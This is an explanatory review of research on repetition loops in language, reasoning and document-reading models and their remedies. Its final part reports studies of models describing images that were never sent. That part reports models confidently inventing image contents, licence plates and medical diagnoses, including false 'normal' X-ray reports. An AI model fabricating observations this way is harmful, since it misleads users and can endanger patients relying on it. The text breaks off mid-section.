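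However, a loop can last until the token limit even when escape is possible, if the chance of escape is very small. Chen and Wang asked Qwen3-4B for structured output such as tables and lists, 360 times with each setting. With the developers' recommended settings, which include top-p, 59 outputs looped until they reached the limit of 3,000 tokens. At the same temperature of 0.6 but without top-p, escape was always possible, yet 53 outputs still looped to the limit. At a temperature of 1, the number fell to 24.

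### Repetition in the training data

Self-reinforcement describes how a loop grows but not where the tendency to copy comes from. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) trace that tendency to the training text. They took five collections of text, including Wikipedia articles, court opinions and scientific papers, and sorted the text in each by how many of its word pairs were repeats. They divided each collection into six parts of equal word count and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part.

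Models trained on more repetitive parts of the training data produced more repetitive text, and their output was more than ten times as repetitive as the data. But sorting the data by repetition also sorts it by subject and style. A repetitive part may contain more lists or stock legal phrases, which could affect the output in other ways.

Another experiment avoided this problem by training on the complete collections. When a word sequence occurred more than once in a training passage, the researchers often hid its occurrences from the model's attention, so the model could not copy from them when predicting the text. As a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

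| Training on Wikipedia articles | Repeated word pairs in the output | Perplexity on real text |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47.1% | 22.0 |
| Random tokens hidden | 38.3% | 23.5 |
| Repeated sequences hidden | 9.8% | 28.3 |
| Text written by people | 3.6% | – |

Hiding the repeats reduced repetition far more than hiding random tokens did. This is the strongest causal evidence in the debate, because the researchers changed one feature of training and measured the result. The higher perplexity means the model predicted real text less well, so copying evidently helps with ordinary prediction. Li and colleagues found that copying helps mainly with words tied to a passage's subject. For example, an article that has mentioned "brigadier generals" once is likely to mention them again.

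They also tested whether newer training methods affect repetition. In text from the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, 47.8% of word pairs were repeats. The share was 15.1% after further training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, and 54.1% after training on instructions built from Wikipedia text with about twice as much repetition. The two sets differ in more than repetition, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with hidden repeats.

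The training data alone cannot explain the tenfold amplification. Xu and colleagues' model was trained only on Wikipedia articles. With greedy decoding, 44.2% of the four-word sequences in its output were repeats. With top-p sampling at 0.9, the figure was 1.4%, close to the 1.1% in human-written text. The model and its training data were the same in both cases, so the amplification came from the decoding.

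### Words that many other words lead to

Fu and colleagues place the cause in language itself. They start from a simplified model, a Markov model, in which the next word depends only on the current one. Their central quantity is a word's inflow, the sum of its probabilities after every possible preceding word:

inflow(w) = Σ p(w | v), summed over all words v

If "in", "of", "at" and "on" are each followed by "the" half the time, these four words alone add 2 to the inflow of "the". Generated text soon returns to a word with high inflow, and each time it does, it can repeat the words that followed it before.

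To measure how easily a text repeats, they add up the chances of returning:

R = Σ tr(B²ᵏ) / (ζn)ᵏ, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

B is the table of probabilities that one word follows another, and tr(B²ᵏ) adds up each word's probability of returning to itself after 2k steps. There are 2k steps because a repetition goes round the same k-step loop twice. The denominator contains ζn, the average number of words that can follow a given word, so a repeat is less likely when more words can follow.

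Under greedy decoding each word has only one successor, so ζn is 1 and the sum can grow without limit. For example, if "first" always leads to "battalion" and "battalion" always leads back to "first", text that reaches either word alternates between the two forever. Unless the text ends first, a greedy Markov model with a finite vocabulary must eventually return to a word it has already used, and from then on it repeats the same sequence.

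Fu and colleagues tested the account by merging pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens, which lowers the inflow. This reduced the share of words in repeated pairs from 5.1% to 3.0% in translation, with a small loss of quality.

The Markov simplification leaves out the self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues measured. In a Markov model, the probability of "oranges" after "love" is fixed, so it can't climb from 0.3 to 0.9 as copies accumulate. Fu and colleagues extend their result to real language models, but only if the models' predictions stay close to a fixed table of probabilities, and self-reinforcement is a large departure from such a table.

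Li and colleagues also question whether inflow explains the repetition. Merging all high-inflow pairs changed 31.1% of the training words and lowered the share of repeated word pairs in the output from 47.1% to 41.9%. Merging only the high-inflow pairs that were also repeats changed 8.1% of the words and lowered the share almost as far, to 43.6%. Merging an equal number of high-inflow pairs chosen at random raised it to 52.4%. The benefit of merging therefore seems to come mostly from removing repeats.

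### Copying circuits

Other researchers look for the parts of a trained network that do the copying. The best-known candidates are induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines them by their behaviour. If token A was followed by token B earlier, and A has just appeared again, an induction head makes B more likely. Suppose a text contains "the cemetery is peaceful" and has just reached "the cemetery" again. The head finds the earlier "cemetery" and makes the word that followed it, "is", more likely. It then does the same for "peaceful".

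Copying by induction heads is useful for names and technical terms, and it lets a model pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites earlier work in which removing these heads eliminated most of that ability. A survey, *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), describes a theory that the same heads cause loops when they come to outweigh the other heads, leaving almost all of the probability on the next copied token.

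In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) studied individual neurons in four models with roughly two to three billion parameters. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each model and compared each neuron's average activity in the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its average activity in the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons became much more active, and their activity kept rising as the loop went on.

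Hiraoka and Inui then set these neurons to zero from the point where new texts began to repeat. The number of looping texts fell by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, and they attribute about 30% of the problem to these neurons. Increasing the neurons' activity produced more loops. In one example, Gemma-2B finished its sentence about sink drains and then copied sentences it had written before the intervention. But activating randomly chosen neurons also caused many loops, so some of the effect may come simply from disturbing the network.

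In Gemma-2B, the neurons and the induction heads were concentrated in some of the same layers, but in the Pythia and Llama models they were not clearly aligned. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) reports that activating repetition features increased repetition more in the small version of GPT-2 than in Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.1-8B.

Identical loops can have different causes inside one model. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 sentences. With greedy decoding, 82% of the continuations ended up repeating. They then made a second set of prompts, each containing only the phrase from one of these natural loops, written twice. Both kinds of prompt led to the same loop. After natural text, the model gave the loop a high probability from the start, and many attention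 heads each contributed a little. After the bare phrase, the probability began low and rose steeply, and some heads worked against the loop.

Two heads contributed in both cases. After natural text, their contribution peaked only after two cycles of the loop, so the copying mechanism may have taken over a loop that something else started. However, the model may have been less confident at first after the bare phrase simply because those prompts lacked the text that had originally led up to it.

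The early confidence after natural text also seems to conflict with the idea that models repeat themselves when they are uncertain. Ivgi and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two. A model may lack the knowledge to continue but still give a high probability to the repetition it produces instead, so the probabilities don't reveal the missing knowledge.

### Seventeen models and 96 random starts

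If the training data determined whether a model loops, models trained on the same data should behave alike. Vera Zúñiga (September 2026) compared 17 existing models in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*. He gave each model two random tokens and took its most probable next token, then gave it only the last two tokens and repeated the process. He did this from 96 random starts per model.

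With such a small window, greedy decoding behaves much like Fu and colleagues' simplified model and must eventually end in a cycle. The census tests whether this cycle is the shortest possible one, a single repeating token. Vera Zúñiga calls a model a funnel if at least 30% of the starts end in a self-repeating token and at least 30% end at the same token. Eight of the 17 models were funnels, and these eight came from seven model families and five training collections. Among them, 33% to 100% of starts ended in a self-repeating token.

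Several of the models had learned from the same public collection, The Pile, and they did not agree:

| Model | Parameters | Starts ending in a self-repeating token | Starts ending at the commonest final token | That token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 43% | 43% | line break |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 5% | 46% | "side" |
| RWKV-4 | 169 million | 0% | 47% | line break |
| Mamba | 130 million | 0% | 57% | "The" |
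| Pythia | 1 billion | 37% | 41% | line break |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 4% | 59% | line break |

Pythia was a funnel at all four sizes in the census, but GPT-Neo wasn't at any of its three. Both are transformers, the usual design for language models, so being a transformer doesn't explain the difference. The larger GPT-Neo models reached the line break more often than most of the Pythia models, but then moved on to another token. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training text determines which token a model reaches, and that something in the trained network determines whether it stays there.

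He also tested the inflow account on 13 models. In 12 of them, the most common final token had a very high inflow, but common words usually do. Compared with the 50 words closest to it in frequency, the typical final token ranked at the 32nd percentile for inflow, where the 50th would mean no effect. Models therefore ended up at common tokens, whether or not unusually many words led to them.

The census is weak evidence of how the models behave in use. The models named in the paper have at most about three billion parameters, and two tokens are a tiny fraction of a normal prompt. When the window grew to 16 tokens, no self-repeating tokens remained in four of six models. Adding nine tokens of text in front could change the result across most of its range. In a companion paper, *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026), Vera Zúñiga tested five explanations for these changes,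 including the length and content of the added text, and all of them failed. A second companion paper, *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (2026), warns that some results of such tests come from how the test is built and give no information about the model.

The comparison is also observational. Models trained on The Pile differ in how they split text into tokens, the order of their training data and many other choices, and Vera Zúñiga did not vary any of these. The census therefore can't overturn Li and colleagues' experiments, in which changing the training did change the output. But Pythia was the only family trained on The Pile that turned out to be a funnel, and the census does show that a model's training text and size aren't enough to predict where this kind of greedy decoding ends.

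### How the explanations fit together

The rival accounts mostly explain different stages of the same process. Ordinary text repeats its subject words, so copying earlier words improves a model's predictions, and training strengthens this copying. Induction heads, repetition neurons and probably other parts of the network do the copying. Each copy makes the next more probable, especially if the prompt gives the model little else to predict from. Greedy decoding or top-p sampling can then exclude the less probable tokens that would end the loop.

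The evidence is strongest for self-reinforcement and the effect of decoding, which researchers have measured in many models. Li and colleagues' experiment with hidden repeats is strong evidence that training data matters, though mainly for models of GPT-2's generation. The evidence is weakest for inflow as a separate cause. Switching off the known repetition neurons leaves most loops in place, and nobody has identified what makes Pythia keep repeating a line break when GPT-Neo moves on to other text. Training both designs on the same tokens in the same order would show whether the design is responsible.

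A model that escapes a loop still lacks the information it needed. When Ivgi and colleagues raised the temperature of Pythia-12B, the model repeated fewer answers, invented more, and gave fewer correct ones. Invented answers can be harder to spot than a line repeated fifty times, because a reader can easily mistake a list of plausible works by a nonexistent artist for a real answer.

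## Loops in reasoning models and document readers, and what reduces them

Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, so by the middle of a hard problem they have written most of the text in their context themselves. Document readers turn page images into text, and their input regularly includes tables, dotted lines and empty pages. Both kinds of model still fall into repetition loops, and one loop can use up the whole token limit without producing an answer.

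### Repeating words and repeating ideas

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. One problem involves pairing twelve letters into six two-letter words, each in alphabetical order. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model, counted the pairings correctly. It then explained over and over, with varied phrasing, that the letters in each word are in order. Eventually it repeated a few versions of that sentence without end.

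A program that searches for repeated phrases detects only the last stage of a loop. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) therefore distinguishes tight loops, soft loops, and endless self-correction that never repeats itself exactly. In one test of a modified 31-billion-parameter model with a repetition penalty, four of eight runs ended in a soft loop and none in a tight one.

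The measured rate also depends on how much repetition counts as a loop. Pipis and colleagues tried several definitions at temperature zero:

| Model | Same 30-gram at least 20 times | Same 10-gram at least 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 89% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 64% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 84% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 49% |

(An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens.)

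The researchers read the outputs that only the looser definition had flagged and found nearly all of them harmless. For example, a calculation may need the same algebraic expression ten times. So they used the strict definition for their results.

### Seven hundred tasks that invite loops

*Circular Reasoning*, from January 2026, introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks that GPT-5 wrote. Three hundred ask for long calculations, such as a square root to hundreds of decimal places. The other 400 are puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, paths through a grid, the Tower of Hanoi, and what a group of logicians can deduce. A numerical loop is a repeating string of digits longer than 500 tokens, and a statement loop is a repeating group of sentences. The table adds the two together:

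| Model | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92.1% | 62.0% | 18.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 66.9% | 50.0% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.6% | 29.3% | 10.7% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 53.2% | 41.2% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (no reasoning) | 52.9% | 19.8% | 17.1% |

These rates are far higher than those for ordinary hard problems. At temperature 0.6, no model looped on more than 10% of the AIME problems. Commercial models looped less on LoopBench. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro looped about 5% of the time in their reasoning modes, though Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash reached 23%.

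Numerical loops were about equally common in reasoning and non-reasoning models. Statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models, in 4% to 45% of tasks at temperature 0.6, compared with less than 3% for other models.

Raising the temperature reduced statement loops more than numerical loops. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, statement loops fell from 61% of tasks to 4%, while numerical loops fell from 31% to 15%. But statement loops are counted only when the same sentences recur, so a model that repeats the same argument in new words at temperature 1 is no longer counted as looping.

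The numerical count also has a flaw, because it can include correct answers. One task printed in the paper asks for 700 decimal places of the square root of 99,980,001, which is exactly 9,999. The correct answer ends in 700 zeros, which the test counts as a loop if the model writes each digit as one token.

### Puzzles without an answer

According to *Circular Reasoning*, statement loops begin when a model can't solve a problem but keeps trying. The researchers sorted an output's sentences into 200 groups by the model's internal representation of them. The sequence of groups began to cycle before the wording did, so the ideas repeated first. They also compared 50 looping outputs with 50 normal ones. In the looping ones, words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent and received unusually high attention from the model just before exact repetition began. This rise in attention may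 not have caused the loops, since it could be a symptom of the model being stuck. Numerical loops instead begin when long runs of similar digits fill the recent text.

In one of the printed examples, Qwen3-32B reached an impasse on a puzzle in which twelve people each make a statement about the others and the task is to find out who is lying. The model found two consistent solutions, one with five truth-tellers and one with four. It treated the puzzle as having only one solution, so it looked for a mistake, found none, and repeated that search in the same words. Working through the twelve statements shows that both solutions are valid and that there are no others.

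Other printed puzzles have no solution. One requires solving a Tower of Hanoi with 18 disks in 6,764 moves, but the minimum is 262,143. Another requires a path through a four-dimensional grid that avoids every point whose coordinates add up to a multiple of three. Each step changes the sum by one, and the sum must go from 0 to 36, so the path has to pass through a point where it is 3, which is forbidden. The correct response is to report that no solution exists, much as the correct response to a silent recording is an empty transcript. If many of the 400 puzzles are like this, LoopBench partly measures whether models can report that a puzzle has no solution.

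### Why a model prefers to restate

Pipis and colleagues attribute loops to what the model failed to learn. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the training texts restate a known fact with probability p and otherwise take the next step. The model easily learns to restate, but the right next step is hard to learn, and the model can't tell it apart from other candidates. If there are n candidates, the model's best prediction gives probability p to restating and (1 − p)/n to each candidate. With p = 0.3 and five candidates, restating gets 30% and each candidate gets 14%. Greedy decoding then restates every time, although the training texts took the next step 70% of the time.

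The researchers reproduced this in a small model that searches for a route through a network with five branches. With greedy decoding, it reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, worse than the 20% expected from guessing. When they added some wrong turns to the training routes so that the model learned to explore, sampling at temperature 1 raised its success rate to 72%, but its routes still averaged 67 tokens, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. In another version, every branch was equally good in training, and the model's errors were small but persistent, so greedy decoding kept returning to the same branches. Every temperature above zero that they tried raised accuracy from 44% to about 99%. Raising the temperature therefore works well when the model has nearly learned the task, but otherwise hides the problem.

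Results from real models fit this account. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of attempts at the hardest AIME problems and 13% at the easiest. Phi-4-reasoning looped more on easier problems, because it often solved them and then kept repeating that it would now give the answer in plain text.

OpenThinker3-1.5B learned from the outputs of QwQ-32B, a procedure called distillation. It looped in 30% of its answers, while QwQ-32B looped in 4%. Most of this gap must come from the smaller model copying QwQ-32B's probabilities imperfectly, because an exact copy could not have looped much more often than the original.

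*Circular Reasoning*, however, reports no clear link between looping and either model size or distillation. Comparing models within a family resolves part of the disagreement. Among the Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the loop rate on LoopBench at temperature 0.1 fell from 92% at 7 billion parameters to 67% at 32 billion, but it did not fall with size in the Qwen3 family. A later distilled model with 8 billion parameters looped on only 23% of tasks, so distillation doesn't have to produce frequent looping. This result is compatible with explaining looping by how well the student model learned, but neither study measured that learning directly in the models it compared.

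### An alarm before the loop

Because ideas start to cycle before words do, a program can in principle stop a loop before it begins. *Circular Reasoning* tests a detector that gives each sentence a score x from the model's internal state and keeps a running total:

S = max(0, previous S + x − r)

Here r is the average score in normal reasoning. If r is 0.1, five sentences in a row that each score 0.6 raise the total to 2.5, while the effect of a single high score soon disappears. The alarm goes off when the total stays above a limit for several sentences.

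Across eight models, the detector caught 64% to 76% of statement loops, typically 40 to 50 sentences before the exact repetition. It also raised a false alarm on 24% to 34% of normal outputs. About half of the test outputs were loops, which makes the detector look more useful than it would be if loops were rarer. If 50 of 1,000 answers were going to loop, a detector with the figures for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B would catch 37 of them and interrupt 228 normal answers.

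### Document readers that never reach the end of the page

Older text recognition programs find the lines on a page and then identify the characters. Many newer ones are vision-language models, which take in the image and write the text token by token, as Whisper does with sound. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested such models on 496 pages in Brazilian Portuguese, including handwriting and legal documents. They counted an output as degenerate only if it reached the limit of 8,192 tokens and contained repeated passages, so loops that ended earlier were not counted.

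Looping rates for unmodified models ranged from 0.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B to 34% for Gemma-3-4b. DeepSeek-OCR, a specialised reader, looped on 22% of pages and GLM-OCR on 12%. The researchers give no rates for commercial services, so their claim that their own models loop least applies only to comparisons with open models. Loops also waste processing time, and Cardoso and colleagues estimate that replacing the looping requests with average ones could cut the total by more than 42% in some scenarios.

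*Towards Real-World Document Parsing via Realistic Scene Synthesis and Document-Aware Training* (2026) links repetition in document readers to tables, forms and lists, where the model has to get the boundaries between cells or items exactly right. It also links repetition to unfamiliar layouts and too little training on whole pages.

### Blank, faded and damaged pages

The AI company Reflection used a document reader to prepare training data for its language model, Beam. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), loops are especially likely on blank or unclear pages. The reader also sometimes produced text for an empty page, much as Whisper does for silence, so Reflection's researchers decide whether a page is blank from the image, ignoring the reader's text. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026) similarly connects loops to uncertain or unfamiliar input.

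These are developers' observations, reported without rates. The Beam report also lists pages with a lot of content among those that cause loops, so a lack of information can't be the only trigger.

In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) ran 17 recognition systems on 175 pages from the archives of the Uruguayan dictatorship, scanned from worn microfilm. Models often got stuck in loops at long rows of dots, which were legible but repetitive. They also inserted words that were not on the page and replaced others with plausible alternatives, even though the models that accepted instructions were prompted to mark unreadable text and invent nothing. Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode had the lowest median error rate, 1.7% of characters, but its mean was 11.2%, so a small number of very bad pages must have raised the average.

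All of these pages came from the same degraded archive, so the study can't show whether clean pages would have given better results. None of these works reports loops or invented text separately for blank, faded and clean pages. A direct test would fade clean pages step by step and count both kinds of error at each step, using the same decoding settings throughout.

### Sampling and penalties

Top-p sampling prevents many loops but can lock others in place, because once a single token's probability reaches p, every alternative is excluded. A low temperature makes this more likely. With p at 0.9, Chen and Wang calculate that applying a temperature of 0.7 before the top-p cutoff lowers the probability at which a token locks from 90% to 82.3%. A higher temperature makes transcription errors more likely, because each position in an account number has only one correct digit.

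Repetition penalties lower the score of tokens that have already appeared. Chen and Wang prove that a penalty with a fixed maximum can't guarantee that a model escapes a loop. Subtracting 1, 2 or 3 from the score raises the repeat probability at which a loop locks in from 90% to 96.1%, 98.5% or 99.45%, but many loops reach even higher probabilities. A frequency penalty grows each time a token repeats, but llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, counts only the last 64 tokens by default, so this penalty also has a maximum.

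Penalties that keep growing with each repeat can damage text that is supposed to repeat. Suppose a page from an account book has 40 rows that read "0.00", and the document reader applies a frequency penalty of 0.1 per copy over the whole page. By the next row the penalty has reached 4, which divides the odds of another zero by about 55. If the zero had a probability of 98% based on the image, the penalty lowers it to 47%, and the reader may output a different number.

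DRY, a penalty widely used with local models, grows exponentially with the length of the passage that the model is copying. To protect formatting, it restarts its count at every line break, colon, quotation mark and asterisk. Those marks are most common in tables and lists, where loops are also most common. Under default settings, Qwen3-4B looped in none of its outputs when asked for prose and in 21% when asked for structured text, while Llama-3.1-8B looped in 7% and 16%. All 199 loops that persisted under DRY in Chen and Wang's tests had at most seven tokens between two such marks.

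Chen and Wang add a second term to DRY that counts how often the same continuation has already occurred and ignores the marks. In 1,800 structured outputs from five models, this reduced the number of loops from 167 to 34, and the number of loops that ran to the length limit from 150 to zero. DRY's original term reduced accuracy on two mathematics tests by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, perhaps because calculations require copying long expressions. Using only the new term avoided that loss, and one output reached the length limit, but the models wrote fewer new items in their lists.

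### Training against loops

Unlikelihood training, which dates from 2019, changes what the model learns. Ordinary training rewards the model for giving the correct next token xₜ a high probability. The new method also punishes it for giving high probability to earlier tokens that are wrong at this point:

loss = −log p(xₜ) − α Σ log(1 − p(c)), summed over all earlier tokens c except xₜ

All probabilities depend on the text so far, and α sets the strength of the penalty. An unwanted repeat with a probability of 50% adds 0.69α to the loss, and one with a probability of 99% adds 4.6α. Because the sum leaves out the correct token, the method doesn't penalize a true repeat in the training text. It still lowers the probability of every other word that has already appeared, including common words and values that should soon appear again. Cardoso and colleagues cite the method as evidence that penalizing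 unwanted continuations reduces loops without much loss of quality.

Their own method, direct preference optimization (DPO), compares whole outputs. For each page x it needs a preferred transcript y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻:

loss = −log σ(β [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under a frozen copy from before, and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred transcript gains probability relative to the rejected one, and β sets how strongly. The researchers collected four models' transcripts of 23,726 pages, added the reference transcripts, and had another model score them all. They kept 49,170 pairs, with looping transcripts as the rejected ones wherever possible.

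| Model | Loops, original | Loops, after ordinary fine-tuning | Loops, after DPO | Quality score, same three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.41% | 1.01% | 0.40% | 0.823, 0.928, 0.927 |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 2.62% | 1.61% | 0.20% | 0.791, 0.917, 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.42% | 1.61% | 1.01% | 0.839, 0.904, 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.60% | 3.23% | 1.41% | 0.549, 0.819, 0.793 |
| Gemma-3-4b | 33.96% | 16.13% | 4.03% | 0.214, 0.640, 0.654 |

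DPO reduced loops in all five models. That agreement matters more than any single figure, since 0.20% is one page and the paper elsewhere gives 0.60% for olmOCR-2-7B after DPO. The training pairs also covered missing text and bad formatting, so the looping examples may not account for the whole reduction. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the quality score fell along with the loop rate. That model had looped least before any training, when its transcripts were poor, so a low loop rate doesn't show that a model reads documents well.

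Reinforcement learning helps reduce loops if the reward targets them. Further reinforcement learning barely changed how often Phi-4-reasoning looped on AIME problems (43% before, 45% after). *LightOnOCR* (2026) describes a document reader trained with a reward that penalised repetition, and the share of highly repetitive outputs fell from 1.14% to 0.50%. HunyuanOCR-1.5's training penalises outputs that are too long or end in repeated fragments. A long table with identical rows could trigger both penalties, so the limits have to fit each type of document.

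Other methods target the point where a loop begins. *FOCUS & RePAIR* reports that correcting a couple of tokens there can prevent the loop. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents Arabic-centred models, describes training on only the token that starts the loop. The training treats that token as the rejected choice and other tokens the model had ranked as plausible as the preferred ones. A further term keeps the remaining scores close to their old values, which should limit the damage to other text.

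*DeLoop* (2026) applies the idea to agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and can repeat the same action. The rejected example is the repeated action, and the preferred one is the first different action the agent took later. If the agent never got out of the loop, there is no preferred action, so the training pairs exclude the worst loops.

### Stopping, retrying and discarding

A program can also watch the output and step in. In *Circular Reasoning*, it inserts an instruction to conclude and give the answer once a sentence has occurred three times or a string of digits 20 times. Within 4,000 further tokens, 58% to 82% of the statement loops ended, depending on the model. Stepping in at the early alarm raised this to between 66% and 88%, a gain of only one to four of the 50 cases per model. These percentages count every case in which the model finished thinking, whether or not its answer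 was correct.

*olmOCR* (2025), a system that extracts text from PDF files, tries again when it can't process the model's output. It also avoids forcing the model to follow a fixed data format as it writes, because a format slightly different from the one in training can cause loops.

Reflection discards looping pages. Its detector uses text compressibility, the repetition of lines and table rows, and the page type to distinguish loops from tables that really repeat. It caught 99.3% of severe loops and wrongly flagged 0.06% of clean pages. Discarding the flagged pages is a small loss for a training collection, but a court or hospital would do better to have a person review them, as with doubtful passages in a speech transcript.

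### What the model writes once it stops repeating

Some remedies replace the loop without checking whether the replacement is right. *DeLoop* favors an action because it is different, and *Jais 3* favors a token because it is plausible under the model.

With Gemma-3-4b, DPO stopped loops on about 60 of the 496 pages but raised the overall score by only 0.014. If those pages had gone from a score near zero to the average of about 0.65, the overall score would have risen by roughly 0.08. Either those pages were still badly transcribed or other pages got worse.

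Pipis and colleagues stopped OpenThinker3-1.5B just before its final loop in the problem about the six words and sampled 50 continuations at temperature 1. GPT-5 judged that 8 of them contained a useful insight, compared with 32 of 50 when the teacher model continued from the same point. Random sampling varied what the small model wrote but seldom produced the missing step.

In a second problem, about numbers divisible by 22, the same model ran into a contradiction and restarted its argument several times with the same error. The loop ended when the model made a new error and based a detailed calculation on it, which a loop detector would have recorded as a recovery.

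A document reader needs a way to leave a gap when it can't read the text. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) describes a model trained with rewards for declining to read illegible parts of damaged documents. On the researchers' own test, the 7-billion-parameter model scored about 28 percentage points higher than GPT-4o in accuracy without hallucinations.

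## Descriptions of images that were never sent

If a user forgets to attach a photo, or the software fails to send it, an assistant receives only a question about it. In March 2026, Asadi and colleagues measured how often commercial models describe the missing picture anyway, and how many benchmark questions they can answer without the images.

### Two hundred questions with nothing attached

Their first test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories that range from chest X-rays and brain scans to birds, handwriting and circuit diagrams. Each question refers to a picture ("What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?"), but no picture is included. A few, such as one about the phase of the moon, would also make sense without a picture, so the researchers added a request to answer from the image. They gave the models no other instructions.

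The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they described the missing picture without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number on a Texas licence plate as "BYR 3342" and the number of people in a crowd as exactly 98. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, and both listed the features that supposedly identified it. Gemini 3 Pro identified a newspaper's language as Spanish at one reasoning setting and Chinese at another, which would be expected if its answers were drawn from the prior.

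GPT-5 also judged the replies, using only their text. A reply counted as a mirage unless GPT-5 decided that it mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. This rule can misclassify replies. General advice about fractures would count as a mirage even if it described no image, while an invented description would not count if it included one hedged phrase.

Ahmed and colleagues checked the same rule against human labels for 420 replies, using the smaller model GPT-4o mini as the judge. For blank images, kappa was at least 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The rule overcounted mainly when the model had received the wrong image, which never happens in Phantom-0, so errors by the judge probably don't explain most of the 60%. The small number of questions is a bigger problem for comparisons. With 200 questions, a rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.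 For a single category of ten questions, the margin is about 30 points.

### Instructions that make it worse

Developers often add a standard instruction when they test models on pictures. Asadi and colleagues tried one that ended "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." This could have helped the models detect that there was no visual evidence, but most of them described a picture 90% to 100% of the time. Ahmed and colleagues saw a similar jump when they tested an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on blank and wrong images. An instruction to answer directly raised its mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%.

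Ordinary training can have the same effect. When Ahmed and colleagues trained this model further on questions that all came with the right picture, its mirage rate rose from 44.7% to 96.4%, and to 100% for blank images. This fits their theory that the training objective doesn't determine what a model should do without a picture. But the correct answers in the training data were typically three tokens long, so the model may simply have learned to reply in a few words, which leaves little room to say that something is wrong.

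The models noticed the missing picture more often in chat apps than through the programming interfaces that developers use. The advantage disappeared when Asadi and colleagues put "Number of attachments: 1" before the question. That line is false, so a model that relies on it has false information as well as no picture. The same thing could happen in practice if a program records an upload but fails to pass the file on.

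### Diagnoses from scans that don't exist

In the medical test, Asadi and colleagues falsely told Gemini 3 Pro in every prompt that there was one attachment, and asked it to describe the user's scan and give a final diagnosis. The prompt had five versions, for a skin mole, an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology image. The researchers sent each version 200 times, changing only the random seed.

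"Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most common results. The "no diagnosis" group includes replies noting the missing image, refusals on safety grounds and empty replies. Diseases, taken together, outnumbered both. They included melanoma, other cancers, and a type of heart attack that requires treatment within hours.

Asadi and colleagues describe this as a bias towards alarming findings. Ahmed and colleagues think it reflects the training images, since people tend to keep and publish images that show something noteworthy. The prompt probably contributes too, because asking for a "final diagnosis" suggests that there is something to diagnose. The experiment did not compare Gemini's answers with what real users' scans show, so we can't tell from it whether the answers are more alarming than they should be.

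An invented normal result could do more harm than an invented disease. In Phantom-0, GPT-5 answered a question about abnormal findings on a chest X-ray with a report in the usual radiology format, concluding that there was no acute abnormality. An invented melanoma will probably send the patient to a doctor, who will look at the skin, but a patient told that an X-ray is clear may do nothing, and no one may ever notice that the upload failed.

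### High scores without the pictures

Models can also answer many questions about images and videos correctly without seeing them. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks of such questions, with and without the visual material. They define the mirage score as the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them. Averaged over the benchmarks, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images or videos, and the averages for single benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

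The prompts were the same in both conditions. Most instructed the model to base its answer on the image, and those for the multiple-choice benchmarks required it to select exactly one option. The scores therefore measure how well a model does when it has to answer, not how often it would decline. The researchers had to lower GPT-5's reasoning effort from high to medium when they removed the images, because at the high setting it sometimes looped until it reached the token limit.

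The paper reports how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on three of the benchmarks: MicroVQA (microscope images), MedXpertQA-MM (expert medical questions) and MMMU-Pro (university subjects).

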